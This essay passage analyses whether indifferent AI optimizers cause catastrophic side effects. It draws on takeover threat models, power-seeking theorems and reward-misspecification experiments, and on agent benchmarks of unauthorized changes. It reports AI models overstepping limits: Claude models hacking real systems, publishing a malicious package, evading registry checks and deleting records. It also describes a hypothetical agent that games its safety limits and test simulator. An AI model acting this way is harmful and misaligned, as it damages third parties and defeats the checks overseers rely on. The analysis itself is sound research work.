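In the river example, harm comes from the people and the program competing for the same water. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a pessimistic conclusion from a model without such competition. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes. The plant program's objective is consequentialist because it scores the cost of a finished plant. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, for instance by how closely they match what a person would do.

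A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there. Marklund and colleagues call its policy, or rule for choosing actions, uninformed because it contains no information about the robot's surroundings or what people want. The contemporary value is the best average outcome that any uninformed policy can achieve, judged by people's real preferences. A robot lying on the floor changes very little, so this is roughly the value of the world as it already is.

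A superintelligent robot that understands its surroundings completely could be given a random objective, such as an untrained network that converts camera images into scores. It would do everything it could to bring about whatever scored highest, and the result "may look nothing like the world as we know it". The primordial value is the best average outcome from fully optimizing an objective that contains no information about people or the environment. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be far below the contemporary value. They place a safety threshold between the two and call anything below it catastrophic.

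Neither robot knows anything about people's preferences, but only the superintelligent one is skilled enough to bring about unusual states of the world, most of which are bad for people. A more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If it acts at random, engineers will hardly ever accept its changes. A skilled agent scored on reducing outages might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns. It could then loosen the safety limits that trigger them and alter the simulator that tests its code, until a much larger blackout becomes likely.

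Random behaviour is safe in these examples because of the agent's starting situation. An untrained robot on an empty floor can't do much, and engineers review the coding agent's changes. But setting the railway junction's switches at random causes a crash a quarter of the time. Incompetence is therefore harmless only if someone has kept the dangerous controls out of the agent's immediate reach.

The gap between the two values also depends on how much the program can affect. If it can only choose among pumps in a catalogue, optimizing a random score will select an odd pump, and the contemporary and primordial values will be about the same. That leaves no room for a safety threshold between them, so the model gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

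### How an indifferent optimizer compares with a hostile one

Marklund and colleagues also expect an agent that maximizes the exact opposite of people's preferences to produce results far worse than the primordial value. An indifferent optimizer can destroy almost everything people value, but an equally skilled hostile one would also produce states that people dread. This preserves Kumar and Garrabrant's comparative claim about the very worst outcomes.

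*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a follow-up published in November, makes the comparison central. It likens indifferent AI to people who cut down a rainforest, which is a catastrophe for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture. The follow-up replaces the contemporary value with a baseline value, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. It replaces the primordial value with an orthogonal value, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

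The degree of catastrophe is then how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. If the baseline is 100, the orthogonal value is 0 and the agent leaves the world at 40, it has undone 60% of what made the world good for people. A robot that knocks over a vase has undone almost nothing. The baseline is usually much higher than the orthogonal value, partly because people have improved their surroundings and evolved to live in them. For example, people evolved to depend on the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere.

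If people's preferences really are unrelated to what the optimizer seeks, the average harm levels off near the primordial or orthogonal value, however skilled the optimizer becomes. That level is far higher than people would accept. An indifferent optimizer that needs the same things as people can push harm above it, so that people do worse than they would by chance. For example, a random division of the river leaves the people downstream a third of the water on average, while a strong search leaves them almost none.

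### How much an objective must contain to be safe

The main theorem in Marklund and colleagues' March paper concerns how much the designer must convey about people's preferences. The answer comes in bits of information, which aren't the same as the bits that measure optimization power. Let r* be what people really prefer and r̂ the objective that the designer writes down. If a fully capable agent that optimizes r̂ is to reach the safety threshold V† on average, then

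I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the amount of information that the objective contains about people's preferences. On the right, V̄ is the primordial value and σ̄ is its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the two probabilities shown. D becomes large when a random objective almost never leads to a safe outcome. In the remaining factor, 1/p, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to cause on purpose, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in.

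A toy case from the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 outcomes is safe and one in a million is attainable. If 99% of policies lead to safe outcomes, an agent that picks a policy at random is safe 99% of the time. A capable agent with a random objective picks the attainable outcome that scores highest on that objective, which is safe only 0.1% of the time.

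Suppose the designer wants the capable agent to be safe at least half the time. Every outcome carries a label between one and a million, and only outcomes with one particular label are attainable in the real environment. The designer doesn't know which label that is when writing the objective, so for each label, the objective must have about a 50% chance of ranking a safe outcome above all the unsafe ones. Raising that chance from 0.1% takes at least about 4 bits per label, so the designer must supply at least about 4 million bits in total.

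Four million bits is only half a megabyte, about the text of a novel. The theorem's pessimistic conclusion depends on much larger numbers. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes. Since any one record is unlikely to be attainable, the objective would have to cover perhaps millions or billions of alternatives.

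The terabyte figure is hard to justify from the formula. For D to reach a terabyte, someone would have to put the chance that a random objective doesn't end badly below one in 2 to the power of several trillion. If that chance were one in 10³⁰, which is already remarkable confidence, D would be only about 50 bits at a threshold of one half. With a billion alternatives, the bound would then be about 6 gigabytes of information about what people want, which is a lot but not astronomical. The theorem gives only a minimum, so the true requirement could be higher.

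### What the result assumes

The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But someone who learns that a blackout in Lyon is bad can guess that one in Marseille is bad too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem for a simple kind of generalization. They sort outcomes into groups and assume that people value all outcomes in a group equally, so an agent that learns the value of one knows the value of the rest. They still assume that the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of attaining the easiest group.

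They argue that this probably doesn't help much. If similar outcomes are about equally attainable, and actions have predictable results, a group is no easier to attain than a single member of it, so a factor in the billions for single outcomes would stay in the billions for groups.

That argument works for narrow groups but seems wrong for broad ones. A capable agent could keep the grid running normally in nearly every environment, though it might never be able to produce one particular set of logs. If people valued all outcomes with a normally running grid equally, p would be close to 1, and the designer would need to convey very little. But they don't, because the grid can run normally while its power plants kill fish or its control software shuts off the poorest district every evening. The size of the bound therefore depends on how large a group can be before it contains something people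 would object to, which the theorem doesn't determine. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to later work.

The theorem also assumes that the agent fully knows its environment. A less informed agent can be safer, and Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can even make it useful. In the theorem, the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns anything about its environment, so the designer can't correct it after seeing what the agent does. Marklund and colleagues expect that regular updates would reduce how much designers must specify in advance.

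Today's AI systems fit the model imperfectly. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces, but developers usually stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen. A frozen system isn't explicitly optimizing an objective while people use it, though it might behave as if it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. A coding agent that learned in training to reduce outages might only repeat the habits that worked there, or it might make new plans for reducing outages on a grid it has never seen. The theorem is relevant only if the agent plans.

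## When people are in the way of an indifferent optimizer

The argument that indifference keeps harm small starts from an objective that has no term for people. Such an objective can still give an optimizer reasons to act on them, as it did for the simulated agent that pushed a person into a river because they happened to be standing in its way to an ice cream. Several researchers claim more broadly that people are in the way of almost any ambitious goal, because they use land, food and energy that could serve the goal instead.

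### Different goals, the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals and gather resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that agents will often pursue them whatever their final goals are. A program that proves theorems and a program that designs bridges could both benefit from more computers, and both would stop making progress if switched off.

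How far this goes depends on the size of the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of fetching a coffee, where survival is useful only until the coffee arrives. Similarly, a program told to prove one theorem needs to keep running only until it finds a proof, but one told to prove as many theorems as possible could use every computer it can get, indefinitely.

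Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between states of a small world and collects a reward in each. Its power is its ability to achieve a wide range of goals from its current state. An action "tends to" be optimal if it is the best choice under most reward functions.

Suppose an agent can turn left into a single room or right into a hallway that leads to three rooms, and it can never leave a room once it enters. If the agent cares about the long run, it should go to the room with the highest reward. Of all the ways to assign four rewards to the four rooms, three quarters put the best room on the right. Turning right is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although none of them rewards being in the hallway. If the room on the left represents being switched off, and the hallway leads to 999 rooms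 instead of three, an optimal agent avoids the off switch in 99.9% of the assignments.

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, though. If they trained nearly every system to stop when asked, a count of all possible reward functions would be a poor guide to the systems that exist. The theorem also concerns optimal agents, although, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, later papers extend it to some agents that fall short of optimal and to some that learn their own goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a counterexample in which the action that brings more power isn't the better choice for most goals, because seeking power can be a detour.

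Turner's definition of power covers only the agent's own options. An agent that backs up its files gains power in this sense without hurting anyone. Gaining power harms people only when the agent does it by taking something they need.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the instrumental convergence thesis is true. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, which neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis, because power is a convergent means under several definitions, but concludes that it predicts behaviour best for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If that is right, the thesis matters mainly for systems that could become that powerful.

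### Soares on energy, sunlight and rivals

In the 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI considers an indifferent superintelligence, the optimizer with the greatest reach. Soares first argues that an AI could build faster by burning plants and animals for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation made years earlier, that burning the life on a square metre yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. That is about right on land, where living things hold roughly a week's worth of sunlight.

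Soares argues that the far larger supply of energy beyond the Earth would not protect people, because it includes the Sun. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would leave the Earth to freeze without acting on people directly. An indifferent optimizer would harvest both the Sun and the forests, as long as the forests contain more energy than it takes to collect them.

The loss of sunlight is the stronger of these two points. The Sun takes about 50 microseconds to give off as much energy as all life on Earth contains, so an AI that already controlled the Sun would gain almost nothing by burning forests, but an AI still confined to the Earth might find a week's head start useful.

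Soares's other main reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real competitor to the first. Soares expects it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to make everything it builds robust against whatever people create next.

Some readers point out that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that people can't yet turn the parts of a cow into something more useful than a cow, and that horses fared badly once there were cars. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Many of those left were kept because people liked horses. An AI that liked having people around would keep them too, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

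### Which of these deaths are side effects

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart AI systems would rearrange the world for their own purposes "and we die as a side effect". That describes only some of the deaths in the argument. An AI that blocked the Earth's sunlight with solar collectors would build the same collectors even if people could live without sunlight, so their freezing is a side effect. Taking the light is instrumental, because the AI would get less energy if it left a gap for the Earth. Killing people to prevent a rival from emerging is also instrumental.

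MIRI's *The Problem*, an overview of the organization's views, describes a harm that is more purely a side effect. Machines that copy themselves could cover the Earth with industry, and their waste heat and other waste could make it uninhabitable within months. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines released another 12,000 terawatts from nuclear fuel, the planet would have to warm by about six degrees Celsius to radiate the heat away, before counting any feedbacks that added to the warming. That is 600 times today's energy use, or a little over nine doublings. Industry that started at today's energy use and doubled every month would reach that level in under a year.

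| Cause of death | Would the AI lose anything if people survived it? | Kind of harm | Does the AI need a model of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI burns living things for energy | Yes, the fuel | Instrumental | No |
| People freeze when collectors block the Sun | No | Side effect | No |
| People overheat as industry grows | No | Side effect | No |
| AI removes people who might build a rival | Yes, its safety from rivals | Instrumental, or adversarial if it plans around their defences | Yes |

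Only the rivalry argument requires the AI to predict what people will do. An AI that knew nothing about people could still cause the other three outcomes, but it would have to be able to run industry on a planetary scale, which a program that designs power plants for engineers to review can't do.

### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Soares's essay in a long comment. He thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance closer to 50% than 99%. He argued that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its total resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since keeping the Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month, or roughly a hundred-billionth of ten billion years.

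Christiano argued that when sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources, even a tiny preference for or against them would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would willingly spend more than that to protect the environment, or even to treat fictional characters well.

MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answers this kind of argument in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, yet Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because it is a small part of his fortune. Someone who spent $77 on each of a random list of things would run out of money long before reaching most of them. Similarly, a superintelligence that would lose little by sparing Earth would need only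 a slight motive to do so, but it would still need one.

Christiano does not dispute that. The disagreement is over whether a real AI would have such a motive. Christiano points out that people care a little about weak creatures, although they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind, and that developers train AI systems to imitate people and to behave considerately. Soares accepts that an AI might well care slightly about something like humans, but doubts that the result would be good for the people now alive. For example, if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on granting wishes, the only survivors might be people who made their wishes very carefully.

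The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* In it, they imagine an AI that grants every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity, and another that counts nematodes as people and builds a paradise for them. They add that an AI that wanted to preserve people might also want to edit them, much as a more capable humanity might preserve nature but remove its parasites. They present these as examples of the wide range of possibilities, not as predictions.

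In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die on average and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. Industrial growth accounts for 15 of those 25 percentage points. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, but sees several ways the motive could fail. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AI systems might be racing one another, so that none could hold back without falling behind. A slight motive might also save only people's lives, leaving them in a shelter while the oceans boiled. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

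Still, Redwood Research and Soares agree about the most relevant case, in which AI systems have all the power and no reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt writes that everyone would then die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. An indifferent optimizer's objective gives it no such reason. Leaving people out of its training makes it less able to manipulate anyone, but also removes the influences that Christiano hopes would make an AI slightly kind, which may remove an easy protection against side effects.

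Christiano gives more weight to the possibility that other powerful agents might care about people and reward an AI for sparing them. That could motivate even an AI with no kindness. But an AI without a model of humans wouldn't know that anyone valued people, and the agents Christiano proposes include alien civilizations that nobody has encountered.

### Trade, law and tolerance

People might also be safe because they are useful. By David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. If both countries want 30 of each and make their own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

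The law of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, not with conquest, in which Freedonia takes Sylvania's land and makes everything itself. If the land that feeds a worker would produce more without the worker, an indifferent optimizer does better by taking the land. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI is so much more productive than a person that it would try to seize the person's resources even with only one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. In that case, trade protects people only if they already have some guarantee against seizure.

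Peter Salib, a law professor, would create such guarantees through the law. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he argues that AI systems with the right to make contracts, own property and sue would be less likely to attack humanity. A participant in another online debate went further, arguing that AI systems would have their own reasons to uphold property rights, because an AI that helped to rob the weak would weaken the rules that protect it from stronger AI systems later. Similarly, human societies don't usually confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, although they could.

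Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting people's, just as people don't consider it theft when a farmer takes a hen's eggs. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, which people couldn't do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of a world run by AI to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and they don't expect such laws to last.

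Much of this disagreement is about how evenly power will be spread. The defender of property rights made an exception for an AI vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a single dominant AI is quite possible. Property law also protects people better against seizure than against side effects. A court can order a company to return a reservoir it seized, but the heat from a billion machines doesn't trespass on any particular person's land.

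Some cases from biology are more hopeful. Ethiopian wolves wander among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People mostly avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and they ignore most plankton. An essay that collects these examples argues that a more capable AI could more easily avoid people as well as kill them, so greater capability alone doesn't make catastrophe more likely.

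This point is reasonable for deliberate conflict, in which an AI compares what it would lose by fighting with what it would lose by keeping its distance. Side effects involve no such comparison. Human indifference has been bad for many rainforest species, a point conceded in the essay.

### Farmland and birds

MIRI compares people threatened by an indifferent AI to crabgrass at a construction site, which the builders don't hate or think about. Farming is a better-documented case. Farms and pastures cover a little under half of the world's habitable land, and most farmers who clear a forest have nothing against the birds in it. About 160 of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species, or about 1.5%, have died out since 1500. Around one in eight of the remaining species is now at risk of extinction.

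The number of extinctions is low partly because the first stages of habitat loss eliminate few species relative to the area destroyed. Ecologists often estimate that the number of species in an area rises with about the fourth root of its size. By this rule, destroying half of a habitat eventually eliminates about 16% of its species, destroying 90% eliminates about 44%, and destroying 99% eliminates about 68%. The last 1% of the land supports the remaining third of the species. Extrapolating from the early losses would therefore probably underestimate the later ones.

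The comparison with AI is loose. Many of the lost birds lived on islands, where hunters and imported animals did more damage than farming. The dodo, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention, disappeared within about a century of the first Dutch landing on Mauritius, partly because pigs and rats from the ships ate its eggs. Counting species also misses most of the harm to individuals. A bird species that survives in one small reserve isn't extinct, but nobody would call humanity safe if 90% of people had died.

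People aren't fully indifferent to birds. They pay for nature reserves, and farmers have reason to preserve some of the natural world because they need living soil and pollinating insects. An AI that needed nothing alive could do more harm than people do. But people can resist in ways birds can't, such as by passing laws or dismantling bulldozers.

### How an optimizer could stop being ignorant of people

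People can resist most effectively if the optimizer doesn't understand them. In a conversation published in 2021, Scott Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discussed whether an AI that worked only on science and engineering could safely remain ignorant of people. Since *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant's main reason for favouring such systems had become that developers could forbid all thinking about people. Garrabrant expected it to be much easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

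Shah mostly agreed that such an AI would be lower-risk while it was only somewhat smarter than people, because it would lack the model of people it would need to deceive them. But if developers made it arbitrarily intelligent, Shah was "way more scared" of it than of a system trained under close human supervision. An AI with goals might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them quickly and then turn on them. Garrabrant answered, "I definitely don’t want us to do this forever." The idea was to use such systems for a limited time and bring human values back in later.

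The two also discussed how supervision itself can give an AI information about people. If developers judge only the AI's results, such as whether its physics predictions come true, their feedback contains little of this information. It contains much more if they also judge how the AI reasons, and Shah made up a figure of ten times as much for a physics system. But judging only results lets the AI find its own ways of reasoning, which might be alien and hard to check. Neither thought the plan likely to work, and Shah rated human supervision more than 100 times as likely to succeed.

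Suppose a more capable version of the plant program both designs and runs the power plants, with the objective of keeping them producing. At first, broken pumps reduce output by 10% and shutdowns ordered by inspectors reduce it by 0.5%, so the program has much more to gain from learning about pumps than about inspectors. After a stronger search has cut the losses from pumps to 0.1%, the inspectors cause five sixths of the remaining loss. Predicting them is now the most useful thing the program could learn, although nobody has added people to its objective. A list of the dates on which the power went off may be enough for a crude model of the inspectors.

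Side effects can speed this up because people react to them. When the fish die, the town complains and inspectors come more often, so they hinder the program more and become more worth predicting. One critic of Greenblatt's estimates similarly argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately rather than die as bystanders. An AI that previously had no reason to harm the town would then have a reason to get past its defences, and the harm would become adversarial even though the AI's objective hadn't changed.

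## Side effects of AI systems as their capabilities have grown

Real AI systems have now caused enough harm to allow some comparison between more and less capable ones.

Damage per task is a better measure of how side effects change with capability than total damage. Total damage also depends on the number of tasks a system performs, which mostly reflects how many people use it. Damage per task is roughly the share of tasks in which the system does damage times the average size of that damage. A fair comparison also holds constant what the systems can affect. If a weak program designs garden ponds and a strong one designs dams, the strong program's accidents will be worse even if it is more careful. The best evidence would come from giving the same tasks and the same access to systems that differ only in how hard they search or how capable they are, and recording how often they do damage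 and how much. Each existing experiment does part of this.

### Larger networks and flawed rewards

In an early test, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) kept the task fixed and made the agent stronger. They used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined the reward they cared about for each simulation, then trained agents on flawed versions of it, nine in total. They made the agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

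In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. In one case, the agent controlled one of the cars joining a motorway from a ramp. Its reward was the average speed of all the traffic, although the researchers cared about average journey time. Small networks let the car join, which slowed the others a little. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the motorway no longer had to make room, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

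That harm is instrumental, because letting the car join would slow the agent down. The COVID-19 case is closer to a side effect. The flawed reward counted health and the economy but not political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, while hospitals were still fairly empty, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. The researchers counted this as worse because people may resent strict rules when they see little sign of disease. The agent would have chosen the same policy even if nobody had resented the rules.

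In the insulin case, whether the larger networks did harm depends on whose interests count as the true reward. These networks lowered the patient's risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored this as harm because they assumed a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At their prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, avoiding one emergency saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks used more than that. Many patients would willingly pay the extra cost to lower their risk.

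In the other four cases, larger networks did no such damage. One agent earned its reward by staying alive in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and so scored more points, the true reward. Capability can also grow in ways other than network size. Another Riverraid reward looked harmless when the researchers varied network size, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same, so measuring optimization power by the flawed reward alone would have missed the change.

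Pan and colleagues chose the nine rewards to be flawed, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often real objectives go wrong. The abruptness is harder to dismiss, because in most cases the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated, and more strongly early in training than at the end, so an early check would have been reassuring. The researchers also built automatic detectors that compared each new agent with a smaller one they trusted. Every detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one of the five tasks.

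### A true score that rises and then falls

A larger network may be a stronger optimizer, but its size doesn't measure how hard it searches. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied the search directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a chatbot's replies for a small model's score and scored the results with the large model.

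The true score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the results fit the formula

R = αd − βd²,

where R is the improvement in the true score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, and α and β depend on the small reward model. When n is large, the KL divergence is about log₂ n − 1.4 bits. The benefit of searching harder therefore grows with the square root of the number of bits, while the loss grows in proportion to the bits themselves, so the loss eventually wins. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

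The formula also implies a gradual decline. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak came at the best of 43 replies, or about 4 bits of divergence, the company would have to pick the best of roughly 180,000 replies before quality fell back to where it began. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula is d(α − β log d), and the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

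The decline fits the link between errors and bad replies that Kwa and colleagues suspect, though extremal Goodhart could also produce it.

Gao and colleagues found that a more capable chatbot did not make overoptimization worse. When they replaced a chatbot of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same. The larger chatbot gained less from optimization because it started out better. Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true score that optimization could reach, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

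In this experiment, harm depended on how hard the search optimized a flawed score, and hardly at all on the ability of the system doing the searching. "Harm" here means replies that another reward model rated as worse, and nobody was hurt. The small reward model also imitates human judgment, so its flaws come from representing what people want inaccurately.

### Agents that do more than people asked

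By 2026 companies were using language models as agents that send email, edit files and run programs, and researchers had started to count the damage these agents did. Whether an agent completes its task turns out to be quite separate from whether it causes damage nobody asked for.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program counts any other change as collateral damage. For example, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two emails with that title. The agent's instructions are to ask when a request is unclear, so forwarding either email without asking violates them. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 15.2%. On the ambiguous tasks, they made unauthorized changes in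 38.8% of runs.

Stronger models did not consistently do less damage. GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs, compared with 17.4% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all 11 models, the published figures for reaching the goal and for collateral damage are almost uncorrelated (about 0.07). However, the goal rates all lie between 86% and 96%, so they do not separate the models well by ability.

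Unauthorized changes varied with what the agent could touch about as much as they varied between agents. Models made unauthorized changes in 9.4% of runs when the email or meeting stood alone, 22.1% when it belonged to a thread or recurring series, and 21.0% when related records sat in other tools. The tasks also differ in other ways, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* treats this as an association, but it is what one would expect if harm depends on how much an agent can reach.

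Coding agents do worse on tasks designed to elicit harmful behavior. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a method that rewrites harmless requests until a computer-using agent does something damaging, and uses a language model to grade the result. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) adapts the idea to shell scripts and replaces the language model grader with programs that check the files afterwards. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file's contents to another and can run twice without appending them again. One agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file.

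To build the test, Chen and colleagues took 200 ordinary scripting tasks and had two AI models reword them, for up to five attempts each, until one of four weaker agents finished the task and did the specified damage. They kept the 150 best of 1,046 such tasks and gave them to four stronger agents that had not been used to build the test. These agents finished 95% of the tasks, and in 58% they both finished the task and did the damage.

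| Tasks | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Office | GPT-5.4-mini: 17.4% | GPT-5.4: 7.5% |
| Office | Gemini 3 Flash: 12.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 5.5% |
| Office | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 12.4% | Claude Opus 4.6: 13.4% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.8: 72.0% | Claude Opus 5: 56.2% |
| Coding | GPT-5.5-Pro: 53.7% | GPT-5.6-Sol: 50.7% |

The table gives the share of all runs that caused unrequested damage. For the coding tasks, it counts only damaging runs where the agent also finished the job. The share fell clearly in three of the five pairs. It rose slightly for Opus 4.6, and the three-point gap between the two GPT coding agents is smaller than the margin of error. Part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage may come from doing less, since it reached the goal in 85.6% of runs, compared with 95.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

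The 58% figure can't show whether stronger agents are more dangerous than the weaker ones Chen and colleagues used to build the test. Every task had already led one of those weaker agents to cause damage, so they are bound to do badly on the set. Comparing the weaker agents with one another doesn't help either. Damaging tasks were easiest to find for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hardest for the older Qwen3-235B, but a task counted only if the agent completed it, so any damage by an agent that failed the task was left out. Human reviewers also judged four of 25 sampled final tasks invalid.

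A more basic limit is that both tests count incidents of damage but don't measure their size. An agent that empties one file and an agent that wipes a company's database would each add one to the total. The results suggest that newer models often do unrequested damage less frequently per task, but they don't show whether the damage that does occur is getting larger.

### Break-ins during security tests

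Some of the damage in 2026 happened outside experiments. In September, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four began as "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

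Anthropic considers the run by Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model read that someone at the fictional target company regularly installed a piece of software that nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to buy a phone number with cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages in sealed environments to inspect them. One machine leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the machine. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

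This run contains all three kinds of harm. Infecting the 15 machines was a side effect, because the model was waiting for a different machine and would have published the same package even if those 15 had been immune. Entering the database was instrumental, because the model was looking for a route to the flag and would have lost this one if the company had kept its login details secret. Getting past PyPI's checks was adversarial, because the model looked for another route to an account when one closed.

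In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked the company in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The download was a means to the task, but the deletions would be side effects unless they helped the model get further. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

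The damage was small compared with the harm caused by dams and pesticide factories, but larger than it would have been if the models had been less capable. Mythos 5 kept going for 1,881 actions, whereas a weaker model might well have given up at the first registration form.

Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a fairer comparison than the incidents, because the models had the same task and access. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may not carry over to real systems.

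Capability doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since the research model behaved better than Mythos 5 but was about as capable. It still continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic suspects that changes in training reduced the tendency to explain away evidence, but says it found no single cause. It also cautioned in July that the incidents "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

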